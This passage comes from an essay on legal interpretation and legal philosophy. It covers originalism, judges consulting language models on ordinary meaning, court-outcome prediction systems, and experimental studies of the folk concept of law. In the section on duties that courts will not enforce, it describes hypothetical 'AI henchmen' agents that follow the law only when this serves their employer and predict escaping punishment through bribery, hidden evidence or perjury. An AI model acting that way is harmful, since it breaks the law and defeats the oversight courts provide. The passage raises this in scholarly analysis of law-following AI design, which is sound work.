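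Dworkin's own method also goes beyond semantic originalism. In *The Arduous Virtue of Fidelity* (2015), a reprint of a 1997 essay, he wrote that integrity might sometimes require a result that contradicts the best reading of the constitutional text taken alone. A judge who follows him starts from what the Constitution's framers said, but must also consider how courts have enforced the text since.

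### Applying the method and choosing it

The claim that textualism depends on moral judgment may mean that judges need moral judgment to apply it. They do in some cases, but in many they don't. A judge can find out that the President must be at least thirty-five years old without any moral reasoning, and on Scalia's reading can often apply the word "cruel" without it too.

A separate claim is that nobody can justify using the method without moral judgment. Textualists' own arguments support this claim because they appeal to democracy and fairness. Gorsuch wrote that Congress and the President approved only the words on the page, so judges who update a statute bypass the people's representatives and unsettle the expectations of those who relied on its original meaning. Kavanaugh argued that citizens must be able to learn the law by reading it and to hold legislators responsible for what they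 enact.

Moral objections also count against a method of interpretation. Marmor observes that the people who wrote the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection did not think it prohibited segregated schools. An originalism that followed their view would imply that the Supreme Court was wrong to rule against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and hardly anyone will accept that. Many originalists respond that the amendment's words, properly understood, did forbid segregation, a position closer to Dworkin's.

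A person can use a method without first justifying it. A tax clerk can convert foreign income at the official exchange rate without a view on whether the rate is fair. If American officials have settled on originalism, a lawyer can discover this and apply the method while doubting that it is good.

### Originalism as existing law

The American legal scholars William Baude and Stephen Sachs argue that American law is already originalist. In *Is Originalism Our Law?* (2015), Baude started from the positivist premise that what officials do determines what counts as law, not from a claim that originalism produces good results. He argued that American officials treat the original Constitution, along with any lawful changes since, as the law. The Supreme Court often reaches results that would have surprised people in 1791, but it almost never says that it is departing from the original meaning.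 Baude and Sachs developed the argument together in *Grounding Originalism* (2019).

If they are right, an American judge should follow the original Constitution for the same kind of reason that an English judge should apply Acts of Parliament. Whether anyone should be a judge in such a system, and keep the promise to uphold its law, is still a moral question, but the judge can answer it once and then identify the law without returning to it.

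One reply is that judges may profess respect for original meaning but mostly not follow it. In many constitutional opinions, they discuss precedent at length and say little about the eighteenth century. Baude and Sachs can answer that people may accept a rule and still apply it badly, as drivers do with speed limits. On their view, the standard that judges appeal to when challenged is what matters. This is reasonable up to a point, but if judges departed from the standard often enough, it would be hard to say they accepted it.

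Baude and Sachs's version of originalism is also permissive, because it allows judges to follow precedent, or to apply a clause in new ways, if the original law let them. This makes it easier to believe that American judges are originalists, but it makes originalism less effective at keeping moral judgment out. If the Eighth Amendment originally required judges to ask what is really cruel, a judge who follows this version still has to ask that.

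A third difficulty is that officials may agree on too little. SCOTUSblog describes all nine justices in *Bostock* as textualists who disagreed only about which version of textualism to use, but those versions gave opposite answers. If American practice settles only that ordinary public meaning counts, it does not settle whether Gorsuch or Kavanaugh identified that meaning correctly. Burger and Powell had the same kind of disagreement over the snail darter, and Dworkin and his positivist critics would explain the *Bostock* disagreement in the same ways.

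### Asking a language model what words mean

If ordinary meaning is a fact about how people use words, perhaps a language model trained on an enormous amount of writing can identify it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, tried this in two separate opinions in 2024 by asking language models for the ordinary meaning of disputed terms. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the question was whether a contractor's insurance policy, which covered "landscaping", applied to a family's lawsuit over an in-ground trampoline. In *United States v. Deleon*, it was whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" them.

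*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reasoning. He thought that models could predict ordinary usage because they learn from text as varied as novels, dissertations, gossip and comment threads. In *Deleon* he was more cautious, and suggested using them alongside dictionaries. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, D.C., also experimented with a model, asking it whether it harms a dog to spend more than an hour in a car when the temperature outside is 98 degrees Fahrenheit. Supporters hope that models will be more accurate than a judge's intuition and will stop judges from picking whichever dictionary suits them.

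Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models are stable enough for this. They took 138 disputes based on real insurance contracts, which more than 1,300 Americans had judged in an earlier study, and asked 15 models about each one in nine wordings. One wording asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no". Others reversed the options, inserted a "not" or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The facts of each dispute stayed the same, but in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once. With the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer in all 138 disputes.

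Some of the instability comes from confusing questions, such as whether one disagrees that a man is not covered, which people also struggle to answer. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were consistent in only a third of cases. GPT-4 did best. Its replies to the plainest wording predicted the majority's opinion 83 per cent of the time, using a cut-off that the researchers chose with the human answers in view. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor, and her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered.

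Earlier tests found the same weakness on fewer cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that Brandon Waldon and co-authors, using two scenarios, changed a model's judgment with small edits to the question, and that Jonathan Choi found large shifts across 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios. A lawyer could exploit this by rewording a question until a model gave the answer the client wanted.

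The models in the 2025 study are now old, and the researchers scored the first word of each reply, so the models could not reason before answering. Models' legal ability has improved quickly since. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on a leading test of legal tasks. They also describe a study in which models judged negligence much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost. Newer models may well interpret texts more consistently, so the 2025 results are stronger evidence against what Newsom did in 2024 than against a judge using current models.

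Even a perfectly consistent model would not resolve the main problem in *Bostock*. If it could predict exactly how Americans would have answered Alito's imaginary survey, that would help Alito, but Gorsuch had already argued that everyday ways of talking about causes do not control the legal test. Roberts joined Gorsuch's opinion, yet a few months later, during argument in another case, he suggested that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers. The model could conduct the poll, but somebody would still have to decide whether the poll was the right test. Experiments also suggest that both a rule's words and its purpose influence ordinary readers, so they may not be strict textualists.

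A model's predictions of what most people call "reasonable" or "cruel" describe conventional morality. They give a judge what he or she needs if the law's moral terms refer to public opinion, but they are only evidence if those terms refer to what really is reasonable or cruel.

### Rules of construction for AI

Developers face the same choices when they write instructions for AI systems. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list the method of interpretation among the decisions a designer must make. The options include textualism, originalism and purposivism, which reads a law in light of its aims. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise ask whether an AI that follows the law should be a textualist or a purposivist, and say that designers must decide such questions explicitly.

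*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) borrows two devices from law to make models apply written principles more consistently. One is revising ambiguous rules, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute, and the other is giving models interpretive instructions that work like canons. Both made judgments about the same rule more consistent. This is useful because an instruction that means something different each time gives little guidance. But consistency doesn't show that a reading is correct, since Gorsuch's and Kavanaugh's methods could each produce very consistent answers that would conflict with the other's.

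Someone still has to choose the canons. A company can choose whichever canons it likes for its own principles. A positivist would say that the designer of an AI told to follow the law has much less freedom, because the AI is supposed to find the law of a particular place and the officials there may already have settled how to read it. An AI that read English statutes by a method English courts reject would get English law wrong, however carefully it followed the words. Where officials disagree, as they did in *Bostock*, designers have no agreed practice to copy. They can make the AI report the disagreement, or they can choose a method and defend it with the arguments about democracy and fair notice that divide the judges.

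## Predicting what courts will decide as a substitute for moral judgment

A designer who does not want to choose between Gorsuch's and Kavanaugh's ways of reading a statute could have the AI predict which side would win in court. Lawyers make such predictions for clients every day. In *The Path of the Law*, an address published in 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that people study law to foresee when courts will turn the force of the state against somebody. By "the law" he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing more.

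Holmes asked his audience to look at law as a bad man would. The bad man does not care about right and wrong, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he has as much reason as anyone to learn what judges will do. To him, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it.

Holmes took the bad man's point of view because he thought that moral words in legal texts mislead people who read them in their ordinary sense. He was not recommending the bad man's way of life. One of his examples was "malice". Three hundred years earlier, a preacher had repeated a story from a book about a man who helped to torture a saint and later died in torment. The man was still alive, heard the sermon, and sued. He lost because the preacher had told the story innocently. By Holmes's time, courts could hold a speaker liable for a "malicious" falsehood even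 if he bore no ill will, so a lawyer who relied on the word's moral meaning would have given clients bad advice.

Prediction appeals to AI designers because it replaces a contested question with one that has a checkable answer. Two people may have no agreed way to settle whether a punishment is cruel, but they can predict whether a particular court will forbid it and check their predictions against the ruling. The predictor also does not need to share the court's values. A foreign scholar who thinks equality is a mistake might predict Canadian equality rulings very well.

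In *Law-Following AI* (2025), which proposes AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agents predict what courts would decide. They worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer would accept, and then act on them. An agent that predicted court decisions would instead defer to the institutions that already have the job of settling what the law is.

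### How a prediction system works

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, built several systems to predict decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Each system took a few words describing a claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a short summary of the facts, and predicted whether the worker won, lost, or had some other outcome.

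A language model labelled 32,030 claims from the tribunal's judgments for training. One of the simpler systems gave each three-word phrase in the inputs a weight for or against each outcome, with the weights set so that its predictions matched the training labels as closely as possible. The researchers tested the systems on 1,128 claims from other judgments, which a human expert had labelled.

These labels do not record exactly what a law-following agent needs to know. A worker may lose because she filed her claim too late, even if her employer broke the law. Criminal cases raise a similar problem. In an article about South Korea, Choi and Oh (2026) argue that choosing whether a system should predict guilt, the legal provision that applies or the sentence has legal consequences.

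### How accurate the predictions are

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, describes a contest that Theodore Ruger and colleagues ran between a computer program and 83 legal experts to predict the United States Supreme Court's decisions in one term. The program used only six facts about each case, such as which court it came from and what kind of party had appealed. It predicted the winner correctly in 75 per cent of cases, while the experts were right 59 per cent of the time. When the experts on each case voted, their score rose to 66 per cent.

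In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues studied 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, half of which had found a violation. Their system predicted the right outcome 79 per cent of the time. A year later Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues published a system tested on about 28,000 US Supreme Court cases from nearly two centuries. Using only earlier cases to predict each term, it correctly predicted 70 per cent of the outcomes and 72 per cent of the individual justices' votes.

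Stiglitz trained a newer kind of model on about a thousand Supreme Court cases since 2010, giving it the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. For the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 82 per cent of outcomes and 74 per cent of votes. People on a forecasting website correctly predicted 76 per cent of outcomes and 80 per cent of votes that term. The Court decides 50 to 60 such cases a year, so the model's lead on outcomes comes to three or four cases. Always picking the party that appealed would give the correct outcome about two-thirds of the time.

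In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other general-purpose language models on every case argued in the next term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the justices' usual ideological divisions rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

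A model can also score well simply because most cases end the same way. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It predicted 77 to 82 per cent of the outcomes correctly, depending on its instructions. The court had found a violation in 77 per cent of the cases, so at best the model got one more case right than somebody who answered "violation" every time. Three law students also rated how thoroughly the model applied each step of the court's legal test, and their ratings were almost unrelated to whether its prediction was correct. Twenty-two cases are too few to show what such models can do, and stronger models have appeared since, but the result is a good reason to compare a model's score with that of a simple guess.

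Asking several models and taking the majority view may not help much. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models, all now old, on disputes that had divided the judges. The models matched the court's decision between 46 and 54 per cent of the time. They agreed with one another more often than with the court, possibly because they had learned from similar legal texts.

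These figures don't show how often an agent would be wrong about everyday law, because the disputes that reach a court are unusually difficult. But the tests also supply information that an agent would not have. Stiglitz's model makes its final prediction after oral argument, which makes the prediction considerably more accurate. The delivery agent has no such argument to use, because it has to decide whether to cross the park before anyone has complained.

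### Predictions from judgments already written

A forecast should use only what somebody could have known before the decision. Claim forms and other early documents are seldom public, so many researchers, including Aletras and colleagues, have taken their facts from the published judgment. The judge who wrote it knew the outcome and may have chosen and worded the facts to support it. As Watson and colleagues report, Masha Medvedeva and co-authors have argued that many systems said to predict decisions only recognise outcomes that courts have already reached. In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues used documents from before the judgment in European human rights cases, and performance dropped, though part of the drop may have occurred because early documents can leave out information that the court later relied on.

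Watson and colleagues measured the problem in their tribunal data. One system used 5,000 phrases, and they identified 200 that seemed to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". The full system scored 62.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to the three kinds of outcome. A system given only those 200 phrases scored 56.1. Two legal experts, who had the same summaries as the full system, scored about 51. So a system can outscore experts when its only information about the dispute is the judge's phrasing.

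The researchers then removed the 200 phrases and retrained the full system. Its score fell only to 61.6, and they conclude that it can still learn something useful from judgments. But a language model had picked out the phrases, and when a law professor checked a sample of 30, the two agreed on only about half, so some clues probably remained. Removing phrases also cannot restore facts that the tribunal left out because they did not matter to its decision. These problems affect Stiglitz's results less, because the briefs and the argument came before the ruling and he withheld the decision date, which can also hint at the outcome.

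### The judge and the scorer

Suppose a highly reliable system predicts that the local court will count cargo bicycles as vehicles. The prediction is useful to the delivery firm, but it does not help the judge who hears the case, because a judge who is trying to work out what the law is cannot answer that question with a prediction of her own decision. Hart objected to predictive theories because a judge treats the by-law as a reason for deciding one way, not as a forecast of what she will do. A trial judge might try to predict how an appeal court would rule, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict.

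Hart developed the point in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* with the example of a game that has an official scorer. Without a scorer, the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Once they appoint one, the scorer's rulings are final, but the rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A player who says "that was a goal" before the ruling is also applying the rule, but without official authority. The scorer may make a mistake, and the mistaken ruling will stand. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", and they could only predict the scorer's rulings.

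If law resembles the ordinary game, a court's decision can be final and still be wrong. Predicting that decision doesn't show whether the court will apply a statute correctly or misread it. Holmes's bad man has no reason to care, since he pays the same damages either way. But the difference matters to a later court deciding whether to overrule the decision, and to an agent instructed to follow the law rather than to avoid penalties.

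Hart added that predictions about courts often succeed because judges accept rules. We can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally because the player treats the rule as binding. A theory that treated the rule as only a prediction would leave out why the prediction works.

Stiglitz notes that, under Holmes's definition, the law also has less meaning wherever predictions are poor. His own model predicts criminal procedure cases poorly. If Holmes were right, a better model would give Americans more law about criminal procedure, even though no legislature or court had acted.

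These objections apply to prediction as an account of what law is. A prediction can still be evidence of the law, much as a reliable solicitor's advice is, and the delivery agent might sensibly use it that way. The strength of that evidence depends on why judges decide as they do.

### Whose moral judgments a prediction repeats

Holmes thought that judges make moral judgments. He wrote that behind the logical form of a decision lies a judgment, often unconscious, about the "relative worth and importance" of competing aims. If he was right, a system that accurately predicts judges' decisions reproduces their moral judgments, though its designers don't have to make their own.

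Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues point out in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) that a system trained on judgments is a model of judges. In common-law countries judges also make law, and ideas about what is morally acceptable change, so a model of past judges may be a poor guide to what a court should do next. A system trained in 1888 on New York decisions, including the lower courts' rulings for Elmer Palmer, would probably have predicted that he would inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. In 1889 the state's highest court ruled against him.

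An accuracy score would count that prediction as wrong whether the court was correcting a mistake about the law, as Dworkin thought, or changing the law, as an exclusive positivist might say.

If people rely heavily on predictions, courts may also get fewer chances to change the law. Stiglitz worries that parties will settle cases that would probably lose under existing law but might have led a court to revise it.

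Predictions of what courts will decide reflect judges' prejudices as well as their principles. Suppose a town's magistrates usually convict couriers of riding inconsiderately but acquit commuters who ride just as fast. A system that predicted their decisions accurately would tell the courier's agent that riding past the playground at fifteen miles an hour is illegal and tell the commuter's agent that it is legal. The by-law makes no such distinction, and neither positivists nor their critics would treat the magistrates' dislike of couriers as a reason to read one into it.

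Predictions can also depend on which judge hears the case. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model receives the facts, the legal question and a profile of one judge's legal philosophy, based on that judge's earlier opinions. Each case appears twice, once with a judge from the majority and once with a dissenter, so the correct answers are opposite. Without the profiles, the two versions are identical and the model must get exactly half of them right. A system that uses such profiles well would be useful to a litigant, but it would be strange for an agent trying to follow the law to treat a delivery as legal only because a different magistrate was sitting.

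### Duties that no court will enforce

*Law-Following AI* points out that many rules bind the executive branch but are unlikely ever to come before a court. Suppose a statute requires a ministry to record every use of a surveillance power, but nobody outside the ministry has a right to sue over missing records. An agent working there could accurately predict that if it kept no record, a court would dismiss the case or never hear of it. If a legal duty is only a prediction of what courts will do, the ministry has no duty to keep records, although the statute plainly imposes one.

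A designer could instead have the agent predict what a court would say if it could hear the case. This gives a more sensible answer in the ministry's case, but nobody can check that answer against a real decision, and checkable answers were the main attraction of prediction.

Even where courts do hear cases, an agent might predict that it will win for reasons unrelated to whether its conduct was legal. The article's examples include bribing or intimidating a judge, hiding evidence, lying under oath and persuading the President to grant a pardon. An agent with these options could correctly predict that its employer would escape punishment for fraud, but the fraud would still be illegal. The article uses "AI henchmen" for agents that obey the law only when doing so serves their employer, and compares them with Holmes's bad man.

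### The Erie guess

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a repair based on how American federal judges apply state law, which they must do in many disputes between citizens of different states. When the state's own courts have left a point unsettled, the federal judge estimates how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess", after a 1938 Supreme Court decision. A federal judge who thought the state court's deciding vote belonged to a justice who takes bribes could not properly use that in the guess. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively propose that, if an agent sometimes has to predict courts, similar limits should apply to its predictions. Predicting courts within these limits is only one way an agent might settle doubtful law.

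The repair requires an agent to separate proper influences on a court from improper ones. In the clearest cases, the agent can do this without knowing which theory of law is right. Statutes forbid bribery, perjury and hiding evidence, and positivists and Dworkin would all agree that a bribe has no bearing on whether the conduct in dispute was lawful.

Other influences are harder to classify. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, one of the cases that Raina and colleagues used, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a restriction on sending printouts to prisoners had a basis in Turkish law because neither side disputed this. An agent trying to determine what Turkish law allows should perhaps disregard that concession, since a different lawyer might have contested the point.

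Honest judicial mistakes are even harder for this approach to handle. Suppose the agent expects the state's highest court to misread one of its own precedents. If the agent includes the mistake in its prediction, it treats the law as whatever the court says it is, as in Hart's game of "scorer's discretion". To leave the mistake out, the agent must work out how the precedent ought to be read, and then the prediction adds nothing.

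The theories disagree most clearly when a court relies on its own moral views. Suppose the agent predicts that the court will find a contract unconscionable because the judges think it exploits the poor. For Dworkin, the judges would be stating existing law if their view of exploitation is sound. For Raz, they would be making new law unless a source had already settled the point. For an inclusive positivist, whether they were stating or making law would depend on official practice. So the agent can predict the decision without a theory of law, but it needs one to know whether its prediction is evidence of existing law.

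A positivist can reply that the agent should copy the court's usual method of reading legal texts, since what that method is is a social fact. But if the judges share no method, as in the snail darter case, the agent can only estimate how many judges will use each method or decide for itself which method is better.

Excluding improper influences also makes predictions harder to test. Court records contain the decisions judges made under all influences, and there is no record of what they would have decided without the improper ones. Designers could remove rulings by judges later convicted of taking bribes, but to remove rulings that depended on prejudice or political loyalty, they would first have to decide which rulings those were. They could instead train a system to predict real outcomes and then ask lawyers to examine its reasons for a particular prediction. The lawyers would need to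 check those reasons even when the prediction was correct, because in Raina and colleagues' study a correct prediction was almost no sign of thorough reasoning.

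## What ordinary people count as law

Legal philosophers often claim that ordinary people agree with them. Raz wrote that natural law theory fails to explain our ordinary concept of law, because everyone knows of laws that discriminate by race or suppress free speech. Shapiro thinks it may count against a theory if it implies that the Nazis had no law. Dworkin observed that we also easily understand someone who says that Nazi law was not really law. Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020), in *The Folk Concept of Law*, collect these remarks and point out that nobody had systematically checked them. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where scholars discuss recent legal writing, people usually assumed, without saying why, that positivism was more intuitive.

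Experimental jurisprudence tests such claims with the methods of psychology. Researchers usually give people a short story about a statute or a rule, change one detail for some of them, and compare the answers. In *The burning armchair*, Flanagan (2023) asks whether this work means legal philosophy is catching up or getting distracted.

Donelson and Hannikainen (2020), in *Fuller and the Folk*, give two reasons why the answers might matter. If a theory tries to describe our shared concept of law, what people say is direct evidence of it. If a theory tries to describe law itself, whatever people think of it, and implies that most people are wrong about this familiar institution, it needs to explain their mistake. Hart would have resisted the first reason, since he denied that studying linguistic usage could settle the problem of wicked laws.

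### Wicked statutes

Flanagan and Hannikainen began with more than 200 students at Maynooth University in Ireland who had not yet studied legal philosophy. The students read about Figuria, an imaginary country whose constitution gives an elected assembly unlimited power to legislate and mentions no individual rights. The assembly passes and publishes a statute that bans interracial marriage because its members believe in white supremacy. Nothing suggests that Figuria's officials have adopted a moral test of law, so under both inclusive and exclusive positivism, the ban is as much a law as any other Figurian statute.

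The students rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they were undecided about whether there is a sense in which the statute is law (4.16) and leaned slightly towards agreeing that it is ultimately "not truly a law" (4.50). Among the students who also rated the ban's morality, those who condemned it more strongly were somewhat more likely to deny that it was truly law.

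In a second study, 172 students each judged one immoral statute, such as a law sterilising people of below-average IQ, and one harmless statute, such as a law requiring new drivers to pass a theory exam. Their average agreement that the statute was not truly a law was 4.74 for the immoral statutes and 3.74 for the harmless ones. Across both studies, 26 per cent of students treated the immoral statute as law without qualification, 30 per cent treated it as law in one sense but not in a deeper one, and 35 per cent said it was not law in any sense. Flanagan and Hannikainen conclude that the ordinary concept of law is intrinsically moral.

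Only serious wickedness had this effect. A third study asked 300 people, half on the political left and half on the right, about statutes on immigration, assisted suicide, drugs and prostitution. Most treated these statutes as law without qualification, and neither side denied that a statute was law just because it served the other side's politics.

The harmless statutes scored 3.74, only just below the neutral midpoint of 4, so the students were barely willing to say that a compulsory driving exam was truly law. This is a reason for caution, because asking what something "really means" may encourage people to doubt things they would otherwise accept. A reviewer raised this problem with Flanagan and de Almeida's *Lawful, but Not Really* (2024), suspecting that a similar pair of questions would make almost any concept seem to have two senses. Flanagan and de Almeida tested the questions on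 concepts that psychologists had already studied, found that the reviewer was right, and replaced the pair with a single choice between three answers.

They then asked 390 people about further cases in Figuria. Some read about immoral conduct, such as a husband's sexual violence against his wife, and others about neutral conduct, such as driving on a licence more than a year old. In some versions the legislature had just lifted a ban on the conduct, and in others it had never imposed one. People could answer that the conduct was lawful, not lawful, or lawful in a sense but ultimately not lawful at all. For immoral conduct, 55 per cent of the answers were "lawful" and 36 per cent were the mixed answer. For neutral conduct, the figures were 84 and 10 per cent.

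The versions without any earlier ban test the view that conduct can be illegal just because it is wrong. Most natural lawyers do not hold this view, though they think that wicked enactments are defective as law. Cicero came closer to it, since he held that whatever is just is always the true law, whether or not anybody has enacted it. Yet people gave the mixed answer about as readily for wicked conduct that nobody had ever banned as for conduct on which a ban had been lifted.

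Each person judged three cases. Of those who judged immoral conduct, 41 per cent called it lawful every time, 23 per cent gave the mixed answer every time, and 3 per cent called it unlawful every time. The rest varied their answers. Flanagan and de Almeida stress that 59 per cent departed from the positivist answer at least once, but with three chances, some people will have done so through carelessness. If we count answers instead of people, "lawful" was the most common answer even for marital rape and similar wrongs. The study clearly shows that immorality affects what people call lawful, but it is weaker evidence that most people reject positivism.

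### Fuller's eight principles

A law can also be defective because of how officials make or apply it. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller described a king, Rex, who keeps failing to make law, once because he writes his rules in a secret diary. Fuller drew eight principles from Rex's failures. Laws must be general, public, intelligible, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable. They must apply only to future conduct, and officials must enforce them as announced. Fuller thought that a system which failed completely on any one of these was not a legal system, and he called the principles law's inner morality. Hart accepted that they were useful but denied that they were moral, arguing that they only describe good workmanship.

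Donelson and Hannikainen tested how far Americans agree with Fuller. One group considered actual laws and, on average, endorsed his principles 50 per cent of the time. Another group considered the "Faraway nations", imaginary societies that anthropologists have just discovered, and said whether their laws could violate the principles. This group endorsed the principles 58 per cent of the time. The higher figure for possible laws is odd, because if some actual laws punish past conduct, such laws must be possible. When a third group answered both questions side by side, the pattern reversed, with 58 per cent endorsement for actual laws and 48 per cent for possible ones.

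People also answered differently when given an example. In a test with 104 people, they endorsed the principles 67 per cent of the time when the researchers stated them abstractly. They also read about particular violations, such as a state that fines anyone who drives above 80 kilometres an hour and anyone who drives below 85 on the same highway. They said such measures were not truly laws only 21 per cent of the time.

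Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues found the contrast between actual and possible laws again in *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, a study of 3,054 people in 11 countries, conducted in nine languages. People endorsed the principles 54 per cent of the time for actual laws and 81 per cent of the time for possible ones. The difference appeared in every country, though it was small in India and the United Kingdom and large in Brazil and Poland. Some people may have taken "there could not be secret laws" to mean that there should not be. Those who answered about possible laws did report thinking more about what laws should be like, but also more about what something must be like to count as law.

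Flanagan and de Almeida think people have two senses of "law". In their view, someone asked about actual laws thinks of whatever legislatures enact, while someone asked what laws could be like thinks of true law. To test this, they asked 299 people about statutes that either followed or violated one of Fuller's principles. One statute set a minimum speed of 40 miles an hour and a maximum of 35 on the same road. When a statute violated a principle, people answered 38 per cent of the time that it was law in a sense but ultimately not law at all, and 36 per cent of the time that it was simply not a law.

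But only 54 per cent of answers called the sound statutes laws without qualification, even though one of them just set a minimum speed of 25 and a maximum of 75. Flanagan and de Almeida suggest that people may have suspected a trick question. Since 27 per cent of answers gave the mixed verdict on sound statutes, the 38 per cent for defective ones is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Breaking a rule's words or its purpose

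In 2019 Irish courts had to decide whether Roderick Jones, an Australian, could become a citizen. The statute required a year's "continuous residence". The High Court read this as unbroken physical presence, so even a day trip abroad would disqualify an applicant. The Court of Appeal called that reading too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel.

Experimenters have asked people about similar conflicts between a rule's words and its purpose, including versions of Hart's park rule. Noel Struchiner and co-authors ran a study of such cases in 2020. According to *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, participants' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule closely followed their judgments about whether that person deserved blame. A rule's wording usually has the largest influence, but people often excuse someone who breaks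 only the words, or condemn someone who follows the words but defeats the purpose.

A positivist can explain much of this, because the purpose of a rule may be a fact about the people who made it. Flanagan and colleagues therefore gave some of the rules evil purposes. In one story, a king limits drivers to 30 kilometres an hour. Half of the 127 students in the study read that the king wanted safer roads, and the others that he wanted to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. They rated how far they agreed that somebody had broken the rule, from 1 to 7. The averages across four such rules were:

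| What the person did | Good purpose | Evil purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Respected both the words and the purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Defeated only the purpose | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Broke only the words | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Broke the words and defeated the purpose | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Defeating an evil purpose made almost no difference to the students' judgments. If they had treated purpose as a fact about the lawmaker, it would have counted as much as defeating a good one. The students seem to have considered a rule's purpose mainly when they approved of it, which is closer to how Dworkin's judge reads a statute than to how a historian would.

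The results of the next experiment are harder to reconcile with any theory of law. A city bans dogs from restaurants because unruly pets have been spoiling people's meals, and a blind person comes in with a well-behaved guide dog. In some versions the owner treats the dog kindly, and in others the owner has put it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four stories like this one, people were asked whether someone who violated a rule's wording but not its purpose had broken the rule. Average agreement was 2.60 when the person behaved well and 4.37 when they behaved badly. Cruelty to the dog is wrong, but it is irrelevant to whether the ban covers guide dogs. Dworkin would let the principles behind the ban affect its meaning, but not an unrelated fault in the person who enters.

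People who said that the kind owner had not broken the rule may have meant only that the owner should not be punished. Flanagan and colleagues tested this by asking 213 people separate questions about blame and about breaking the rule. The difference was smaller but did not disappear, with averages of 4.06 and 4.74 for people who broke only the words of the rule.

People followed the text more closely when they had time to think. Another 359 people applied eight rules, including a ban on cars in the park. Some had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait fifteen seconds and explain their answer in writing. When somebody broke a rule's words but not its purpose, people judged that the rule had been broken in 52 per cent of the hurried answers and 67 per cent of the slower ones. When somebody defeated only the purpose, the figures were 43 and 26 per cent. If police officers react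 in the same way, moral views may affect how they apply a rule on the street more than how a court applies it later.

People also seem to care about fair warning. In one study, 404 people judged whether guests had broken a host's rule against shoes in her apartment. The rule was meant either to keep the floors clean, which a guest could easily guess, or to reduce noise, which is less obvious. People judged mainly by the rule's words when its purpose was hard to guess. When the purpose was easy to guess, they thought guests who defeated it had broken the rule slightly more clearly than guests who broke only the words. It made no difference whether the guest actually knew the purpose, so people were apparently considering what the guest should have known.

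According to Flanagan and de Almeida, *Rule Is a Dual Character Concept* (2023) found the same two senses here as in the work on wicked statutes. People thought that someone who violated only a rule's wording had broken the rule in a shallow sense, and that someone who defeated only its good purpose had broken it in a deep sense.

### Lawyers and the need to agree

Donelson and Hannikainen also surveyed 73 members of American bar associations, with a median of 25 years of legal experience. They answered much as lay people did, endorsing Fuller's principles 47 per cent of the time for actual laws and 67 per cent for possible ones. Lawyers in the 11-country study showed the same contrast.

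Lawyers differ from lay people when applying a rule. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues compared judgments about rule-breaking at 15 sites around the world. People generally followed the letter of a rule over its spirit, but the strength of this tendency varied with how much their moral views affected their answers. Legal experts were more inclined to set their moral views aside altogether.

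Hannikainen and co-authors (2022) suggest a reason why lawyers might have developed this habit. They had pairs of people play a game in which both players gained by giving the same answer but could not communicate. This made people follow the words of a rule more closely. Two players who disagree about what would be fair can still both see what the words mean, so the literal reading is an obvious answer for both to choose.

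The game shows that people who disagree can find common ground in a rule's words. Raz and Shapiro think people need law to provide such common ground, and the finding may help explain why lawyers rely on the text. But the game does not show that only the words make law, because a follower of Dworkin would count the need to agree as a moral reason for reading statutes literally.

### Whether the answers are evidence about law

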